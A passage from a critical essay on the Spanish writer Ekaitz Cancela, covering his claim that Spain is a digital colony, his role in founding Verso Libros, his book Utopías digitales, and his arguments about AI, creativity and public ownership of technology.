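The same essay contains evidence against the thesis. Cancela wrote that the Spanish state still allows some democratic command, and that Spain's economy had grown faster than any other large eurozone economy. Borrowing costs had fallen so far that Spain was no longer labelled part of the European periphery. He thought this growth was fragile, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Spain is a colony on the edge of the world economy. He also reported that Teresa Ribera, a former Spanish minister who now runs EU competition policy, had led a campaign that brought in four billion euros in fines from American technology companies in 2025, which would be an unusual role for a politician from a colony.

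Spain's imperial past makes the word even more awkward. In *Surveillance Punitivism*, Jiménez and Cancela (2021) traced Spanish policing to colonial rule and accused the country's elite of turning colonial legislation against racialised and dominated groups. *Surveillance Punitivism* cites four reports by porCausa and Cancela's 2014 study of immigration coverage in the newspaper ABC. Jiménez and Farías later drew on the article in *Liberal Governments, Authoritarian Policing*, a study of Spanish policing between 2011 and 2024. A former empire can become dependent on foreign companies. But if Spain is both coloniser and colony, readers need to know which Spaniards are colonised, and the migrants at its southern border are in a very different position from a ministry that buys software.

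García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) try to make the vocabulary more exact by distinguishing three uses of "digital colonialism". They accept the term where writers see a continuation of historical colonialism, but would replace it with "data extractivism" where it is only a metaphor. The second term seems to fit Spain, which also has a say in EU rules that others want to copy. In the Latin American debate, Internet Policy Review's *Data centres or data colonies?* recommended the EU's reporting requirements for data centres as a precedent.

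It is also unclear whose colony Spain would be. Lucci (2025), in *Spain’s ‘Digital Sovereignty’ ends in Beijing*, accused the government of putting up barriers to American companies while handing its networks to China. The piece is a polemic, and its claim about American companies fits poorly with the planned data centres. But Lucci reported that in July 2025 the government gave Huawei 12.3 million euros to maintain the state's wiretapping system, long after Cancela had described European governments abandoning the company under American pressure. Spain buys sensitive technology from both American and Chinese companies, so it depends on foreign suppliers but still has some choice between them.

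## Utopías digitales, Verso Libros and his work since 2023

While Cancela was calling Spain a digital colony, he was also working on a more hopeful book, *Utopías digitales. Imaginar el fin del capitalismo* ("Digital utopias: imagining the end of capitalism"). It came out in 2023 and was the first new work from Verso Libros, a publishing house he had just helped to found.

### A Spanish Verso

Verso Books, founded in 1970, publishes left-wing theory from London and New York. *Verso Libros* (Vázquez and Cancela, 2022), a statement posted on the Verso Books website on 9 November 2022, announced a Spanish-language partner that would open on the outskirts of Barcelona in January. Of Simón Vázquez and Cancela, Vázquez was the experienced publisher. He had co-founded the Catalan house Tigre de Paper and worked at Bellaterra. Together they set up Radical Books, a worker-owned cooperative, and Verso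 Libros is one of its two imprints. The other, Manifest Llibres, publishes in Catalan and has no tie to Verso Books. In the interview *Simón Vázquez* (2023), Vázquez called the Spanish and English Versos "twinned". They share a name and many authors, but the Barcelona cooperative runs the Spanish list. It launched with a crowdfunding campaign.

The founders planned 40 to 50 titles a year, which is a lot for a house of this kind. Vázquez himself put an independent publisher's output at ten or twenty when he blamed the big groups for flooding the shops. Cairn.info's *Editorial Verso* page lists 33 of its books, the latest from 2025, though the platform may not carry everything. The listed authors are mostly established names, such as Régis Debray, Aimé Césaire and Giovanni Arrighi. The launch statement had also promised young authors whom the universities and the market were holding back, and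 Cancela, at 29 or 30, was the first. As a founder, he did not need to convince an outside publisher, but Prometeo in Buenos Aires took the book on a year later.

In 2025 Verso Libros published Morozov's *Los Santiago Boys*, in Cancela's translation. Casas (2026) reviewed it for Teknokultura, the journal that had printed Cancela's earlier translation of a Morozov talk. The nine chapters come from a podcast, which Morozov based on more than 200 interviews. They cover Cybersyn, the Chilean factory network that Cancela had held up as a model in 2019, and Stafford Beer, the British consultant who designed it with Salvador Allende's engineers. Casas warmly recommended the book and drew attention to its portrait of Beer, who leaned towards technological solutionism, the belief that technical products alone can solve social and political problems. Beer called the computer a machine for freedom and,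 in Casas's reading, credited his futuristic operations room with almost magical powers. Cancela often cites Allende's Chile, so it is to his credit that he translated a history that includes this side of Beer.

Cancela has been a founder, an author and a translator at Verso Libros. It is less clear whether he still has an editorial post there. When he spoke in Argentina after the book's publication, the newspaper La Voz introduced him as an editor at The Syllabus and a member of its parent foundation, but did not mention Verso Libros. The publisher is well connected. Parlato (2025), in *L'editoria militante a Barcellona*, names it among the organisers of a forum for radical publishers, alongside Verso in London, La Fabrique in Paris and the American magazine Jacobin.

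### From denouncing to proposing

Cancela told La Marea that he did not want to explain digital capitalism again, because people already know what it is like, and that denouncing it is not enough. Asked whether anything escapes it, he said he would have answered no in his 2019 book, but now thought everything does. Sharing a joke is a human impulse that predates platforms, even if a platform decides how long the joke can be and collects data on who liked it.

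That answer goes too far, and it is hard to reconcile with the book's own claim that human life has shrunk to paying a few platforms for experiences. But it gives him a starting point, because if people already cooperate and invent things without being paid, a socialist can build on that without waiting for a new kind of person.

Cancela (2024) attacks two habits of the left in the introduction to *Utopías digitales*. Some communists, he writes, want to plan the economy by algorithm, as if Amazon's only fault were that the people do not control it. Others describe technology companies as so powerful that readers can only despair or buy something more ethical. He puts the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff in the second group and says that her criticism of Google and Facebook leads to "Apple style" capitalism, in which privacy comes with a phone costing about 1,000 euros. This is unfair to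 Zuboff, who has called for laws against the trade in behavioural data. His criticism of the planners is better, and it applies in part to his own 2019 book.

Each chapter describes how things are and then how they could be. The book starts with undersea cables, data centres and chips and ends with cities, states and international alliances. Cancela criticises "Homo Davos", his name for the person that the elites who meet at Davos take everyone to be. He explained the term to Planas Bou (2023) for El Periódico. It covers the precarious worker whom software constantly audits, the consumer who discovers films on Netflix and partners on Tinder, and the start-up founder who can raise money only by finding some way to extract data.

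### What he asks of the state

Cancela wants people to think of the state as free software, which anyone can inspect and change. He told Planas Bou that it was stupid for Airbnb to run Barcelona's housing infrastructure when the tenants' union could, or for Uber and Glovo to organise work that could belong to the postal service and the food unions. He thinks the state should break the monopolies so that people hold their own data and decide what to do with them. He also suggested a public, more sophisticated version of Google Books, in which readers could request translations. Software would do the dullest part of the translation and professional translators would do the rest.

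He has little confidence that existing governments will do any of this. He argues that the pandemic left companies with more power inside the state, and he fears a state that works like an app store, where people have to pay for every basic service.

His view of Europe in the same interview is confused. He said that its dependence on American infrastructure would not change, because Europe never had the military research budgets that built Silicon Valley. He argued that it should therefore stop competing and build public services outside the market, such as a library in place of Google, and then said that this was now technically very easy. But a public search service for Europe would still need data centres full of chips that Europe does not make, so it would still be dependent. Cancela made a stronger point about who gains from the present policy. He said that Telefónica keeps its market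 share in the name of sovereignty while signing cloud agreements with Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Cables, chips and lost causes

The first chapter is good on material history. By Cancela's count, 428 undersea cables provide more than 99 per cent of the world's connectivity. Their predecessors were the telegraph lines that British companies began laying after 1851. The companies insulated them with gutta-percha, a tree latex over which Britain had a monopoly. By the estimates he cites, the industry destroyed some 88 million trees between 1857 and the early 1890s. The great powers paid for the lines and decided whom to connect.

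As an alternative he offers SEACOM, a cable that links eastern and southern Africa with India and Europe. Mostly African investors paid for it, which spread ownership beyond the old powers, but it is an awkward model for him because a private company owns it and sells its capacity for profit.

Europe made 44 per cent of the world's chips in 1990 and now makes 9 per cent, and the European Union has a 43-billion-euro plan to reach 20. Cancela considers that race pointless. He would have each region make enough components for its own needs, share knowledge with its neighbours and replace devices less often. His example is East Germany, which spent its last three decades trying to build a computer industry. According to Navarro Ruiz (2023), who reviewed the book for the journal Pensamiento al margen, he attributes the failure partly to distrust among the Eastern bloc countries and partly to a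 preference for military over commercial uses. He still takes the attempt as evidence that a country could organise such an industry differently. But he also writes that no region today controls chip production from design to manufacture. A plan for regional self-sufficiency has to explain first how to get round that.

The last chapter draws on the Non-Aligned Movement, the alliance of countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. In the 1970s its members pressed for a different economic order, Allende warned the United Nations about the power of multinationals, and the UN debated a binding code for them. Navarro Ruiz adds that the discussion then moved to bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where companies had more influence and voluntary commitments prevailed. Cancela would like to revive the alliance and keep the internet as a common heritage of humanity.

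Most of these causes lost, which Cancela would not deny, since he describes utopias as memories of roads nobody took. But they did not all lose for the same reason. A coup ended Allende's experiment, while East Germany had thirty years and caused many of its own problems.

### A vote on a shop

Cancela's most practical idea is the distinction between automating and modelling. He told La Marea that automation replaces everyday tasks to raise productivity, and that many of those tasks are so pointless that a better society would not have them. Modelling, in his sense, uses computers to show people different scenarios and courses of action, especially on development and the environment, so that they can choose between them. For example, a planner might start from a future without economic growth and work out what would have to change.

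His example is a neighbourhood where a multinational wants to open a franchise. He asks why residents have no tool that shows them the relevant data and then lets them vote on whether they would prefer a local shop or a space they run themselves.

Such a tool would need data and models as well as a way to vote. Suppose a coffee chain wants an empty corner shop. Residents would want to know how it would affect rents, how many people it would employ and on what pay, and which nearby cafés might close. Landlords, banks and the chain itself hold much of that information, so the city would need the power to demand it. Somebody would then have to model what would happen under each option and state how uncertain the results are. Those results would depend on what the model counts, and one that includes jobs but ignores rents would favour the chain. Cancela sees this problem, and he wants citizens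 to help design the models as well as vote on the results. The city would also have to decide who votes, since the barista who would get a job there may live on the other side of town.

EU rules on services are a further obstacle. Authorities may not refuse a permit because the market does not need another business, or let competitors help decide on an application. A vote by residents and local café owners against one chain would probably be unlawful. But cities can restrict types of shop through planning rules if they have a good public reason. Residents could use a model to choose the rules for their street before any company applies, which is closer to what Cancela means by modelling.

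### Libraries and Google Scholar

Cancela's favourite existing utopia is the public library. He told La Marea that nothing is more anti-capitalist, because a library lends books without regard to property or price and preserves knowledge, whereas social networks multiply rubbish. He considers Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and Sci-Hub its digital counterparts, and said he could not have developed the book's understanding of technology without Sci-Hub.

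He does not count Google Scholar, the free search engine for academic work. He argued that Google makes no direct profit from it but gains standing among academics, a lot of data and protection against a rival. Google could close the service at any time, and researchers would lose what he called the only way into scientific literature. He asked why university libraries had not built an alternative.

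Some universities already run their own research indexes and repositories. The University of La Rioja started Dialnet, a large index of research in Spanish, in 2001, and the University of Murcia's open repository holds Navarro Ruiz's review of Cancela's book. Google Scholar helps readers find papers, while Sci-Hub gives them copies, often in breach of copyright. Sci-Hub is no safer than Scholar, because it depends on its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, and publishers have won court judgments against it. Cancela is right that a company can withdraw a service that a whole profession relies on, and that Google has little reason to improve one that makes no money. Dialnet suggests that steady public funding for the libraries that already do this work could be a more conventional remedy than Sci-Hub.

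### Two readers

Navarro Ruiz, a philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid, called Cancela one of the leading Spanish-language writers on technology and power. She praised his rigorous analysis and valued his attempt to offer alternatives when culture is full of dystopias. She also contrasted him with Aaron Bastani, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who expect automation to free people from work and whose optimism she considers naive.

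She disagrees with Cancela only about the "entrepreneurial state", the idea that governments should lead innovation. He infers from the pandemic that the state lacked the capacity to act democratically. She cites writers who instead attribute the state's weakness to its being one actor among many in an international economy, with a corporate class too varied and spread out to identify with any one government. She calls the difference small, but if she is right, winning over a national government would not be enough to build what he wants. She allows that his goal may be one that people can approach but never reach.

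The La Marea interviewer was more sceptical and told Cancela that, after his pessimistic 2019 book, he now sometimes exaggerated what technology could do once capital no longer controlled it. Cancela replied that he did not expect technology to solve the great problems, and he rejected geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, as solutionism. He said computers can help people map a problem and organise to face it, but the climate crisis needs some kind of socialist answer. He added that he was offering a modelled alternative, not fully automated luxury.

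This is a fair reply on the climate, but it works less well for the preface he wrote soon afterwards. There he declares that without digital technologies utopias would never exist again, although Thomas More published Utopia using a printing press.

### Freedom after Milei

That preface, dated Bilbao, February 2024, is Cancela's most ambitious piece of theory from these years. Javier Milei had become president of Argentina two months earlier, with a chainsaw as his emblem and freedom as his slogan. Cancela asks how the right came to be associated with freedom. He argues that the left concentrated on needs, meaning food, housing and decent jobs, and ceded creativity and pleasure to the market.

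He traces the mistake to the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute among economists over whether a planned economy could work without market prices. Otto Neurath and Oskar Lange argued, against Mises and Hayek, that it could. Cancela complains that they treated the coordination of society as a question for economics and mathematics, when people also coordinate through conversation, festivals and art. Drawing on the Welsh critic Raymond Williams, whose *The Long Revolution* Verso Libros had just published in Spanish, he argues that creativity is part of ordinary life and not limited to artists. A workers' institution could therefore take the carnival or the dance hall as its model. People would invent things together there and carry what they learned into the rest of society.

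Cancela suggested that Argentina let neighbourhood groups and cultural projects use the data centres, satellites and fibre network owned by the state company ARSAT. The idea is sensible, and a government could test it with a modest pilot scheme.

The larger theory is incomplete. A carnival can coordinate thousands of people for a weekend, but that kind of coordination can't determine how much insulin a hospital should order or which of two factories should get the copper. Hayek's argument was about choices like these, and Cancela mostly doesn't address them. He should also have dropped the question of whether gulags might have worked less as forced labour camps and more as social centres.

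The text needed more editing. Cancela writes that ARSAT has 44,000 million kilometres of fibre, almost 300 times the distance to the Sun given in his first chapter. In the digital copy of the Argentine edition, two footnotes contain only a reminder that text is missing.

### Artificial intelligence

Cancela gave his main views on AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He told Planas Bou that companies would use it to make people do the same work much faster, without giving them more free time. He dismissed ChatGPT itself as Google with a slightly more advanced function. He said that if pupils could copy their homework from a chatbot, this showed that the education system was based on memorising. He wanted schools in Barcelona to have AI trained on much smaller data sets, for more creative kinds of learning, and he wanted citizens and social movements to direct AI as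 a public service.

He developed the public option in Córdoba, Argentina, after the New York Times had sued OpenAI for training on its articles. In *La inteligencia artificial no es inteligente ni es artificial*, an interview with La Voz after his talk there, he said that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial because it feeds on the unpaid work of writers, musicians and artists. Unpaid work is a good reason to object to how companies build AI, but it has no bearing on whether AI is intelligent. He proposed a basic income for these workers, and models trained on reliable data from public universities that could recommend articles, books and podcasts to students. He said the data should belong neither to Silicon Valley nor to individuals, and that people should decide to share them. He did not say what the basic income would cost or who would pay it.

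In the La Marea interview, Cancela quoted the sound engineer Andrew Scheps as saying that technology helps to keep the creative process moving but that AI cannot create anything new, and agreed. He added that the early Soviet computer scientists knew their machines could not replace the brain, because the two have different structures, and that AI lacks human spontaneity. He pointed out that cars and planes have not replaced legs. He argued that AI should extend human intelligence, as libraries and other cultural institutions already do.

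The claim about novelty was already wrong when he made it. In October 2022 Nature had published a paper on AlphaTensor, a DeepMind AI system that found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 47 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49. A far larger result followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse". The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is out of practical reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Scheps was talking about music, but Cancela endorsed the remark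 as a general truth about AI, and his argument from the structure of the brain would rule out new mathematics as much as new music. His comparison with legs also works against him, because a car is built nothing like a leg and still takes people to places they could not have walked to.

This also weakens his distinction between automating and modelling. He treated automation as a way to speed up stupid tasks and reserved invention for people, but companies can now automate some invention too. The 2024 preface has the same problem, because it assumes the market can never fully absorb human creativity.

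His arguments about ownership do not depend on any of this. If a machine can find new results, it matters more who owns it, who chooses the problems and who gets paid for the work it learned from. The reasons for wanting AI to extend human intelligence also still hold, since they concern what people should want from machines, not what machines can do. But his remedy now looks too small for the problem. A model trained on university data might guide students to better reading than TikTok does, but the companies he wants to replace would still control the most capable systems and decide what they work on.
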